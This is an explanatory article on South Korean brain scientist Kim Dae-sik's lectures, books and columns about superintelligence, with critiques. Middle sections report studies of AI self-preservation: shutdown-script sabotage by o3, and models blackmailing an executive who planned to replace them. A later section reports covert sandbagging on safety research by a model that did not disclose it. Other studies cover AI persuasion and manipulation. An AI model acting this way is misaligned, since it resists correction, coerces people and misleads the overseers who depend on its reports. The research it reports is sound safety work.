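# Kim Dae-sik's Korean television lectures on AI, superintelligence and humanity's future

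## Kim Dae-sik, his television programmes and his books

Kim Dae-sik (김대식) is a South Korean brain scientist and a professor of electrical engineering at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). He explains artificial intelligence (AI) to the general public on television and in lectures, columns and several books he has written or co-written. He is best known for warning that a machine far cleverer than people might decide what happens to them, and he also often discusses how AI is already changing the way people work, converse and think. English-language pages spell his name in several ways, including Kim Dae-shik and Daesik Kim.

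### From the visual cortex to AI

Kim trained in Germany and received his doctorate in 1994 from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and Darmstadt University of Technology, according to his university's page on him, KAIST's *김대식*. A weaker source, *Kim Dae Shik* on the fan-edited television website MyDramaList, covers the years before and after the doctorate. It lists two first degrees from Darmstadt, in psychology and computer engineering, and later assistant professorships at the University of Minnesota and Boston University. The KAIST page mentions neither American post. The Minnesota post is at least plausible, since the university is a major centre for high-field MRI (scanning with very strong magnets), which KAIST lists among Kim's specialities.

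KAIST names three papers as Kim's main work, all about the brain. Nerve cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that respond to similar angles lie together, so the cortex contains a sort of map of angles. If an experimenter covers one eye of a young animal for long enough, the map for that eye breaks down. Kim's 1994 paper in *Nature* reported that moving the cover to the other eye restored the map precisely. A 2000 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* used functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood as a stand-in for nerve activity, to identify the columns of cells that make up such maps.

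The third paper, published in *Nature* in 2010, combined functional MRI with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen nerve cells respond to light. A review article, *Optogenetic approaches for functional mouse brain mapping*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and calls it the first of its kind. The researchers sent light pulses down an optical fibre to excitatory cells in the motor cortex of rats and saw activity in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Scientists still only partly understand how the blood signal measured by functional MRI relates to the firing of nerve cells, so it helped to know exactly which cells had set off the response.

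None of this is research on AI, but it is linked to AI by the idea of reverse engineering, which appears in the name of Kim's laboratory. Reverse engineering means taking a finished device apart to learn how it works, often in order to build another. KAIST now lists AI and machine learning first among his research fields. So Kim knows the brain, which people often compare with AI, and he works among engineers, but the research that made his scientific reputation does not concern how language models behave or how fast they will improve. He is well informed on those questions, but as a researcher from a neighbouring field.

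### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the "Mosaic moment"

Koreans were interested in AI well before ChatGPT. In Seoul in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go (baduk in Korean). The sociologist Kim Hong-yeol (2023), in *챗GPT, 뉴사피엔스의 탄생* ("ChatGPT, the birth of the new sapiens"), describes the match as AI's most dramatic entrance into Korean life. He says people could watch AlphaGo but couldn't try it, so AI remained a mystery to nearly everyone outside the field. He thinks the language model GPT-3 drew little public notice in 2020 for the same reason.

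The match made AI a popular subject in Korea, but people followed it as spectators. A Korean university newsletter, Seoul National University Asia Center's *챗GPT에서 시작된 AI와의 전면적 대면* (2023) ("The full encounter with AI that began with ChatGPT"), similarly judged that people could think of AlphaGo as remote from them because it could only play Go. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, directly affected teaching and research.

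In his book *AGI, Angel or Devil?* (2025), Kim Dae-sik calls ChatGPT the "Mosaic moment" of AI, after the web browser that in 1993 let ordinary people look at web pages by pointing and clicking. The technology underneath Mosaic had existed for years, but only specialists had used it. In extracts published by the Korean-book seller Librairie Coréenne, Kim argues that for fifty years only experts had practical experience of AI, so everyone else imagined little beyond self-driving cars and killer robots. ChatGPT's interface let people use AI by typing in their own language. He expects consumers to come up with uses that no expert has thought of, and the companies that spot those uses first to become the next technology giants.

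This holds up well as an account of public attention, and the indifference to GPT-3 is good evidence for it, but it is less exact as history. Many people had used AI before 2022 without thinking of it as AI. Seoul National University Asia Center gives the example of machine translation, which was already common in many fields. ChatGPT also differed from a browser, which only displays pages that other people have made, because OpenAI had trained the underlying model further, using human ratings, so that it followed instructions and held a conversation. Kim's forecast about companies fits the precedent. Mosaic faded within a few years, and firms such as Google and Amazon, which worked out what the public wanted from the web, made the great fortunes.

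Kim's later arguments depend on distinguishing three kinds of AI. One is generative AI, which learns patterns from existing data and produces new text, images or other data. Kim explains that about ten years earlier, AI had learned to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Then came the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Kim says it discovers rules for how pieces of data combine, including rules nobody knew existed. With enough data, a system that has learned such rules can produce new examples as well as sort old ones. Kim considers it obvious that creating data matters far more than telling existing data apart.

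AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence, which Kim abbreviates to ASI, means AI that far exceeds human intelligence. The publisher confuses the two in its sales copy for Kim's book, which refers to "a superintelligence capable of performing all tasks humanly possible", a description of AGI. In Kim's extracts, AGI comes first, then ASI, and he describes only ASI as a mind beyond human understanding.

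Autonomy is an AI's capacity to set or pursue goals without being told each step. A system could in principle be very autonomous but not very intelligent, or the reverse.

### Lecture programmes, talk shows and what Kim has appeared on

Korean television has lecture programmes, in which an expert teaches a studio audience or a panel of celebrities. Many countries have no close equivalent. The lecturer chooses the order of the argument and has time to develop it. A recent example is a series on EBS, the public educational broadcaster, with the geneticist and neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. Jung (2026) reported in November, in *EBS to air lecture on AI and free will by Kevin Mitchell*, that the series covers AI, free will and evolution.

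On a celebrity talk show, by contrast, the hosts lead the conversation, which is usually about the guest's life. One example is *You Quiz on the Block*, on the cable channel tvN. TenAsia's preview of one episode, *Lee Ha-nui was a YG idol trainee*, listed a pop duo, an actress, a professor and a Yale psychiatrist, who would all talk about having a talent outside their day jobs. A scientist on such a programme chats with the hosts and perhaps gets a few minutes to discuss the science.

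MyDramaList credits Kim with two television programmes, both as a guest. These appearances are his best-documented television work, though the site mainly catalogues drama and entertainment and could easily have missed a lecture series. Joking takes up much of the conversation on such programmes, so any claim he makes there about the future of humanity has to be brief.

Kim began speaking publicly about ChatGPT within months of its release. On 27 February 2023, he gave a press conference in Seoul for a book he had written with the chatbot (Hwang, 2023, *ChatGPT sparks trend in publication and sales of related books*, Korea Herald). On 20 March, he was due to give a public lecture on how ChatGPT would change the world, part of a humanities series at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan. The university said he would offer a neuroscientist's view of whether humans and machines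 can go on living together.

The first of the two television credits is episode 334 of *You Quiz on the Block*. MyDramaList does not give the episode's air date or describe what he talked about.

The other is much better documented. On Thursday 14 May 2026 Kim was the guest on *Problem Child in House*, a KBS2 show whose Korean title means roughly "the problem children of the rooftop room". Sports Kyunghyang's preview, *‘Problem Children of the Rooftop Room’ neuroscientist Kim Dae-shik* (2026), names six regular members, including the model Hong Jin-kyung and the comedian Kim Sook. Kim Sook had asked an AI about house prices and got false answers, and Hong had asked one for financial advice. Kim Dae-sik offered a method for reducing errors and remarked that "most of what AI tells you is a lie". Taken literally, that is wrong about the models of 2026, but the preview is an AI translation and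 may have made his remark stronger.

The conversation then moved to AGI and which people in the room it would eliminate first. An (2026) reported on the broadcast the next morning in *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT*, quoting Kim's prediction that AI may have autonomy in three to five years. The headline refers to Kim's earlier advice on YouTube that people should address AI in honorifics, the polite forms of Korean used for elders, superiors and strangers. He now called that advice his "biggest mistake" on the platform because he should have kept the trick to himself. He also described it as half joking and half serious, which leaves viewers to guess which parts he meant.

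### Books, essays and a column

Kim develops his ideas at greater length in his books. His *김대식의 인간 vs 기계* ("Kim Dae-sik's Human versus Machine") came out in 2016, the year of the AlphaGo match. His next main book on AI was *챗GPT에게 묻는 인류의 미래* ("Asking ChatGPT about the future of humanity"), published by East Asia in 2023 with Kim and ChatGPT as joint authors. In it, Kim questions ChatGPT about love and human relationships, justice, happiness, the dangers facing humanity, God and death. The credits include a team of translators, which suggests that the conversation took place in another language, presumably English. By Hwang's account, ChatGPT at first gave vague answers to abstract questions, then more concrete ones as the questioning became more organised.

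*챗GPT에(게) 묻다* ("Asking ChatGPT"), an article in a Korean journal of literacy research, applies the book's method to the book itself. The reviewer asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing each to review the book, then analysed the results. ChatGPT's review read smoothly but offered little fresh perspective. Bard repeated its vocabulary and began sentence after sentence with the Korean word for "also". If that was the standard of chatbots in 2023, whatever is original in Kim's book probably comes from the questions.

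In April of the same year, Kim (2023) argued in *챗GPT에게 묻는 한국의 미래* ("Asking ChatGPT about Korea's future"), an essay for the Seoul National University Asia Center, that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 point to the automation and mass production of intellectual labour, which only humans had done until then. He also wrote a preface for the Korean edition of a book on AI by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne uses the preface as a selling point on its page *The Post-AI World*.

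Kim's first column for the Asia Business Daily, *Art in the AI Era* (March 2024), is also about mass production. It begins with the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who worried in the last century that photographs and films would erase the difference between an original and a copy. Kim thinks generative AI takes this worry further because machines can now mass-produce imagination. Tolstoy needed six years to write *War and Peace*, and Kim wonders whether a machine will someday write a novel of that length in six seconds. He argues that people should go on making art to keep asking what human existence means, and that art's most important task may be to remind people that they are still human.

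In the column, Kim also wrongly credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with calling ChatGPT a "statistical parrot". The phrase that caught on in English, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Chomsky has been just as dismissive in other words, so the error doesn't undermine Kim's argument.

Two books followed in 2025, both dated 18 August in the bookseller's listings. The first is a 268-page collection of interviews that Kim made with the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon, who uses generative AI in her own work and also holds a series of conversations with him under the name "AHA". Librairie Coréenne gives the book the awkward English title *between humans*. The same page also has "cyber humans", very likely because a translation program misread the Korean word *sai*, "between". The two authors call people alive today Homo Medius, the human in between,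 because they see them as standing between the civilisation that Homo sapiens built and an unknown one that AI will make.

The fifteen people they interviewed include an evolutionary biologist, a novelist, an architect, a film director, an executive of the K-pop company SM Entertainment and the head of a start-up that makes AI chips. The interviewers also gave a generative AI information about each interviewee and printed its answers beside the real ones for comparison. Not all the interviewees share Kim's worries. The biologist, Choi Jae-cheon, thinks people see AI as an adversary because they are afraid, and that they should get over their fear and work out how to live with AI.

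*AGI, Angel or Devil?*, at 260 pages, is Kim's fullest treatment of advanced AI. Its first two chapters cover the Mosaic comparison and the rise of generative AI. The third, "Scary Imagination", moves from near-term changes to extreme dystopias, and the fourth discusses the future of Homo sapiens. Much of Librairie Coréenne's text about the book is the publisher's advertising, which gives about equal space to a rapturous case for AGI and a terrified one, then recommends symbiosis. The extracts in Kim's own words lean towards worry. In the introduction he writes that the present may be the last, very short "golden hour" before AGI fully arrives. In the closing chapter he admits that his worries may be too pessimistic, then explains why he would still rather prepare for the bad outcome.

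## The argument that a machine smarter than people would decide their fate

Kim's pessimism rests on an argument about power, which he puts most compactly in *Will AI Also Try to Have a Unique Self?*, a newspaper column of 31 October 2024. No chicken wants to be fried, but people can fry and eat chickens because people are smarter. Kim defines power as the ability to impose something unwanted on others, and he holds that on Earth intelligence has always been power. He suggests that if the planet had a constitution, its first sentence might be that the smartest being can change the Earth as it wishes. So far that being has been Homo sapiens. Once a machine is the smartest being, he argues, it will decide what happens to people according to what it wants, much as people now do with chickens.

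Kim admits that nobody knows what such a machine would want, because nobody has ever dealt with one. Kilnam Chon's *Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) attributes a similar remark to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

Kim joked about the argument on KBS2 in May 2026. An reports that he explained his advice about honorifics by saying that politeness might improve a person's chances of survival if AI ever took over the world. In Sports Kyunghyang's preview, he puts himself first on the list of people AGI would eliminate, because he signed a petition against AI development when ChatGPT came out. He probably meant the open letter of March 2023, which asked only for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. He added that even appearing on a programme with him could be risky. In these jokes, Kim assumes that the machine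 is in charge without explaining how it would gain control.

### Does the smartest being get its way?

The chicken example supports the argument less clearly than it seems to. Kim dates Homo sapiens to about 300,000 years ago, and human brains have been roughly their present size since then. Archaeologists date the first domesticated chickens to only about 3,500 years ago, so humans were the smartest species on Earth for nearly 99 per cent of their history without farming poultry. Viruses also make people ill every winter despite having no intelligence.

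Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They point out that people today are biologically similar to people of the distant past but are much more powerful because of their knowledge and tools, and they count AI as one of those tools. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan added in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability.

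Kim partly answers this in a different column, *The Secrets of the Universe AI Will Discover, Humans May Not Understand*, where he explains how intelligence became a source of power. An animal that understands more can predict more. A hunter who has noticed that zebras drink at the river every morning can hide there and wait. Understanding causes also lets people produce events themselves, so they can make fire by striking flint instead of waiting for lightning. Kim writes that nature then became a tool for people and was no longer their fate.

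On this account, intelligence produced the tools, and chickens would not have invented them given another 300,000 years. That seems right, so Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified Kim's premise but not refuted it. Intelligence gave people power slowly, through materials, institutions and the work of many people. A machine would not have to repeat that history, because laboratories, bank accounts and computer networks already exist. It would still need access to them, which people can grant, sell or lose to a thief. Kim does not discuss access in his column, but much of the disagreement about how dangerous a very clever machine would be is about access.

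The biologist Choi Jae-cheon raised a different objection when Kim interviewed him in 2024 for *Evolutionary Biologist Choi Jaecheon Talks About AI and Humans*. Choi grants that people are the smartest animals by most measures, though he notes that termites build air-conditioned towers without a blueprint and would outlive him in a desert. But he doubts that intelligence explains human success. After more than twenty years of observing nature, he thinks that organisms that cooperate do better than those that don't. But if Kim is right that AIs can share everything they know the moment they connect, machines would be formidable at cooperation too.

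Kim does not argue in the column about whether a machine will surpass human intelligence, but others do. Twenty-two researchers, including Hinton, published a paper in September 2026 on what would happen if AI took over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", a period of explosively fast progress. They warn that in the extreme case, people could lose control and die out. Kim Beom-su (2026), in *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* ("Humanity perishes if it cannot control an AI intelligence explosion" versus "AI won't run wild"), set their warning beside a flat denial from Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on.

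In *The Future of Homo Sapiens and AI Sapiens*, Kim Hyungon also expects superintelligence but rejects Kim Dae-sik's conclusion. He looks forward to a humanity that makes unlimited use of superintelligence. The two disagree about whether the machine will want anything for itself.

### Maslow's hierarchy applied to machines

To work out what a machine would want, Kim first asks what people want. He uses the sequence of human needs that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943. In Maslow's account, people first satisfy the needs of the body, then look for safety, then love, then esteem, and finally "self-actualisation", which means becoming everything one is capable of being. Kim rules out bodily needs because a machine has no body to feed, and love and esteem because they would mean nothing to it, which leaves safety and self-actualisation.

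Psychologists have long doubted Maslow's sequence of needs. Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research in *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976) and found little support for it. This hardly weakens Kim's argument, since he concedes that Maslow has critics and in practice uses the hierarchy as a checklist. A bigger problem is that he says people share these needs because they belong to one species that evolved in one environment. A machine has no such history, so his explanation gives no reason to expect it to have any of the five needs. Researchers at another KAIST laboratory, the Brain x Machine Intelligence Lab, make the related point on their website that even brain-like AI does not necessarily think like a brain.

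Human needs can also get into a machine indirectly. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who wanted love and esteem and often wrote about them, and a model can reproduce the behaviour that goes with those wants whether or not it has them. So Kim may have ruled out love and esteem too quickly. His own joke about honorifics suggests this, because politeness would protect a person only from a machine that cared about respect, or at least acted as if it did, yet in the column Kim says that esteem would be meaningless to machines. The elimination list is easier to reconcile with the column, since a machine might remove its opponents without resenting them.

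### Wanting to stay switched on

Kim's argument that an AI would seek its own safety is the strongest part of the column, and it relies almost not at all on Maslow. Once an AI understands that it can think, he writes, it would want to keep that ability. Seeing that it cannot finish the tasks people have given it if it ceases to exist would be reason enough, even without a fear of death.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, including survival and more resources, even if it has no malice. Lee Jeong-il (2026), in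 *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* ("AI answered: 'Get rid of the humans'"), retells Hinton's grim version for Korean readers, in which an AI told to cut carbon dioxide identifies people as the main source and decides to get rid of them.

Five days after Kim's column appeared, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning in a lecture at Korea University. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio*, he said an AI that gained control of its own rewards might try to keep that control forever. Unlike Kim, Bengio made his warning conditional, saying that machines may develop a drive to preserve themselves if people do not change how they design them.

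*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine can be designed to have a task and still have good reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a machine is designed to maximise a person's benefit, U, but is unsure whether its plan will help. If it acts at once, it can expect the average value of U. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it shows the person the plan and leaves the switch within reach, the person will stop a bad plan and allow a good one, which gives an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. That is never lower than either alternative. For example, if a plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm, acting at once is worth 2 on average and deferring to the person is worth 6. The result depends on the person judging well and on the machine being truly uncertain, and engineers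 do not yet know how to guarantee that uncertainty in a language model.

Researchers began testing the idea on real systems in 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. This behaviour seems to fit Kim's argument closely, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind interpreted it as confusion about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they found that the sabotage disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

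*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues with Anthropic, offers evidence that is harder to dismiss. It put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, where each model could read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. In another, the emails indicated that the replacement would pursue the same goal. By Kim's logic, the model then had no reason to resist, because the task would still get done, but every model tested blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. The models almost never did so when there was no threat and no conflict of goals.

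The behaviour Kim predicts does occur, at least in contrived situations, but his explanation covers only part of it. Some of it may be imitation of the many stories in which a cornered machine fights back. Training can also reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas.

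### The wish for a separate self

Kim's argument ends with the unusual claim that what a future AI may want most is a self of its own, separate from all other AIs. People think fast, he says, but language is too slow and ambiguous for them to pool their thoughts completely, which may be why each person developed an independent "I". AIs can share all their knowledge and experience as soon as they connect, and two AIs with the same knowledge and experience are in the end identical. Unlike ants, which also live in a collective but cannot conceive of an individual self, an AI would inevitably know that such selves are possible. Kim pictures a machine that meditates to find one.

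Nearly every part of this appealing idea has problems, starting with its doubtful claim about human thought. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing or solving a Rubik's cube, which would make thought no faster than speech.

The claim about machines holds for copies of the same network, which can exchange what they have learned by averaging their internal numbers. Hinton often stresses this advantage over people. Models with different designs cannot do this, because the numbers in one mean nothing in the other, so they have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do.

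Two systems with the same knowledge are still separate systems. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer can know the same case file by heart and want opposite verdicts. Two copies of an AI would also begin to differ as soon as they received different questions. The biologist Richard Dawkins spent several days talking with a chatbot called Claudia. *Is it Claude or Claudia?* (The Korea Times, 2026) discusses the story mainly for what it suggests about gender. If Claudia was the ordinary Claude under a pet name, she ran on the same network as the Claude other people were using, but her history with Dawkins set her apart.

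Even if all AIs were identical, they would not necessarily mind. An AI could know that something is possible without wanting it. The wish also fits badly with Kim's previous step, in which an AI wants to survive for the sake of its task. If a thousand identical copies share the task, losing one hardly matters. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a program that can copy itself exactly has much less reason to protect any particular copy. Choi raised a similar doubt with Kim. He was not convinced that a being with a self must think it has to go on existing, and he pointed out that living things, which cannot last forever, continue by reproducing.

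Kim probably reached this idea through the word "self" in "self-actualisation". Maslow meant fulfilling a self that a person already has, whereas Kim uses the term to mean acquiring one. A machine closer to Maslow's meaning would try to become as good as possible at whatever it does, which might make it more dangerous than a machine seeking a self.

### Ants and pets

Kim's 2025 book, *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, looks at the relationship from the human side. In extracts printed by Librairie Coréenne, he describes the human brain as the product of chance evolution, probably just good enough for survival. He says an AI's brain can grow without limit, so a superintelligence might understand causes that people cannot grasp however patiently it explains them, just as ants will never understand relativity. In the earlier column on science, his example was quantum mechanics. Kim's extracts are mostly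 questions. The publisher's blurb is more lurid and describes humans bowing to machines in what may be "a reality already upon us".

"Without limit" is an exaggeration, since a larger network needs more chips and electricity, and each further gain tends to require more of both than the last. The comparison with ants is also poor, because people, unlike ants, have language in which things can be explained to them. They also have writing, mathematics and computers, and can work through an argument over years that none of them could hold in mind at once.

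Go offers some evidence that people can learn from a machine that outplays them. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, commentators at first took it for a mistake. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), and found that human play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. The players still lose to the programs but have learned from them, as an ant could not learn from Einstein. Go is a narrow game with fixed rules, though, and a superintelligence that worked on physics or politics could leave people much further behind.

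Kim reverses the familiar question of what AI should be for people and asks whether people will be necessary, meaningless or merely amusing to AI. People keep pets that are of no use to them because they enjoy it. He asks whether we want to be like those pets, and why a machine would need humans at all.

This is the most useful of Kim's comparisons because it shows that a gap in intelligence does not settle how the smarter side behaves. In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to ban the trade in dog meat from 2027. Koreans had changed their minds about what dogs were for, though dogs were no smarter than before. That supports Kim's claim that what the stronger party wants decides the outcome. But people keep pets out of affection, and Kim rules out love as a motive for machines in his column. On his premises, then, people cannot count on being kept as pets unless engineers manage to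 give machines something that works like affection.

Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, rejects the idea that humans and AI are two species and treats AI as a small part of the technology people use to automate things. As the title suggests, a technology can be lethal without being a rival species.

### Autonomy in three to five years

On the KBS2 programme, Hong Jin-kyung said that when she got annoyed with ChatGPT, it suddenly answered her with emotion. Kim replied that AI may have autonomy in three to five years, which points to 2029–2031. An's report doesn't include a definition of autonomy, and whether the forecast is bold or already out of date depends on what Kim meant by it.

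Lim Heui-seok (2026), in the Korea University slides *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business*, uses "autonomy" in a modest sense. A person gives one instruction, and an AI agent (a program that acts as well as answers) chooses its own tools and delivers the code or the report. AI already had that kind of autonomy when Kim spoke, and by the autumn it had much more. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. People still set the goal, however, and close supervision was still normal elsewhere. At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

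Kim may well have meant something stronger. In his conversation with Choi, he said AI experts most fear that systems will develop free will as they grow, and added that an AI might behave as if it had autonomy and a self whether or not it did. The second point is more useful because anyone can check whether a machine departs from its instructions for reasons of its own, while nobody has a test for whether it has free will.

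There are early signs of that. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16 per cent when the same kind of work was presented as AI capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was holding back. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but could not find the exact cause. A model that holds back in this way has not set itself a new goal, but it is no longer just carrying out somebody else's.

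Autonomy of this sort does not require superintelligence. J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, thought Stephen Hawking was right to see an existential danger in the widespread use of autonomous machines, but wrong to worry about machines outsmarting people. If Bishop is right, Kim's offhand forecast deserves more attention than his example of the chickens.

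## What he says AI does to work, love, conversation and thought

Kim thinks AI can harm people before superintelligence arrives. In *AGI, Angel or Devil?* he complains that people picture dangerous AI as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and on KBS2 he talked about what chatbots do to the people who already use them. Researchers can test some of these claims now, but they can't yet test his forecast of a machine that wants a self.

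### AI as a cult leader

Kim writes in the extracts from Librairie Coréenne that people should really worry about AI that gaslights them as a cult leader would. Koreans use the borrowed word "gaslighting" for almost any sustained psychological manipulation, so he probably means a machine that gradually takes over a person's judgement. It could do this without being cleverer than the person, but it would need their time and trust, which many people already give chatbots.

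AI is good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, and rate it again. The AI moved opinion about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it about 8 points after roughly eight hours of paid preparation, and professional canvassers moved it about 7. In a separate test, where people could donate up to a pound of real money to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

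The AI's method differed a lot from a cult leader's, though. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Persuasion depended heavily on how many checkable claims a persuader made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

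A cult works on its members for much longer than 14 minutes and doesn't tell them what it is doing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to this, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

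That counts against Kim, but not decisively. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a cult leader brings it up himself, and hardly anyone builds a life around an economic policy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs more like those of a cult. In the experiment, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less convincing. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. A real cult leader would also try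 to keep followers away from anyone who might correct him, which the experiment did not include.

People may resist an AI manipulator less than a human one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with a language model over questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change them.

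Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Kim worries about manipulation, but most of the research is about persuasion. Even for persuasion, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI models are changing minds on a large scale, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Kim's comparison probably fits a small minority of people who are deeply attached to a chatbot much better than it fits the public. Still, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

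### Dating an AI

Kim's evidence about love is weaker. He cites "British data" showing that men would prefer to date an AI if they could, and adds that many women would choose a smart AI over a stupid man. He gives no name, date or sample size for the British survey, which makes it impossible to trace with confidence. It cannot be the survey of 2,000 British adults on dating discussed in Skinner's *I love my robot, but does my robot love me?* (2025) or Public First's *New Polling on AI and Dating* (2026), because both appeared after Kim's book.

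One candidate is a survey by EVA AI that the Mirror, a British newspaper, covered. According to VICE's *Most Men Would Marry Their AI Girlfriends If It Were Legal*, 83 per cent of the men surveyed believed they could form a deep emotional bond with an AI girlfriend, and 78 per cent would consider making an AI replica of an ex. EVA AI sells AI companions, so the figures also serve as advertising. Believing that one could bond with an AI is also different from preferring it to a woman. The polling company YouGov asked British adults about robots in a survey that seems to be older. Verdict reported that two-thirds said they definitely or probably would not be friends with a robot, and that respondents liked the idea of romance with one even less.

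Kim also predicts more broadly that many people will fall in love with AI. This prediction doesn't depend on the survey and is already coming true on a modest scale. In *Teen boys are choosing AI girlfriends over real ones*, Royle (2026) quotes a professor who sums up the appeal as "maximum control, zero rejection". *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a long-term randomised trial of chatbots that varied in how much they tried to form a relationship with users. This variation had some effect on how attached users became, but personalising the AI made no measurable difference to their social or emotional health.

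Kim wonders whether love for a chatbot would be true love, and suggests that what seems fake today might feel natural to a later generation. The answer depends on whether love has to be mutual. A person's feelings for a chatbot can be real, but Kim argues elsewhere that love would mean nothing to a machine. On his view, then, the chatbot would not return those feelings, however natural they came to seem.

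### Prompting one's friends

On KBS2, Kim cited a recent paper that found people had changed how they talk to each other over three years of talking to AI. He added that more young people reportedly speak to friends as if writing prompts, because they dislike harsh criticism. An does not name the paper. It may be a study by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

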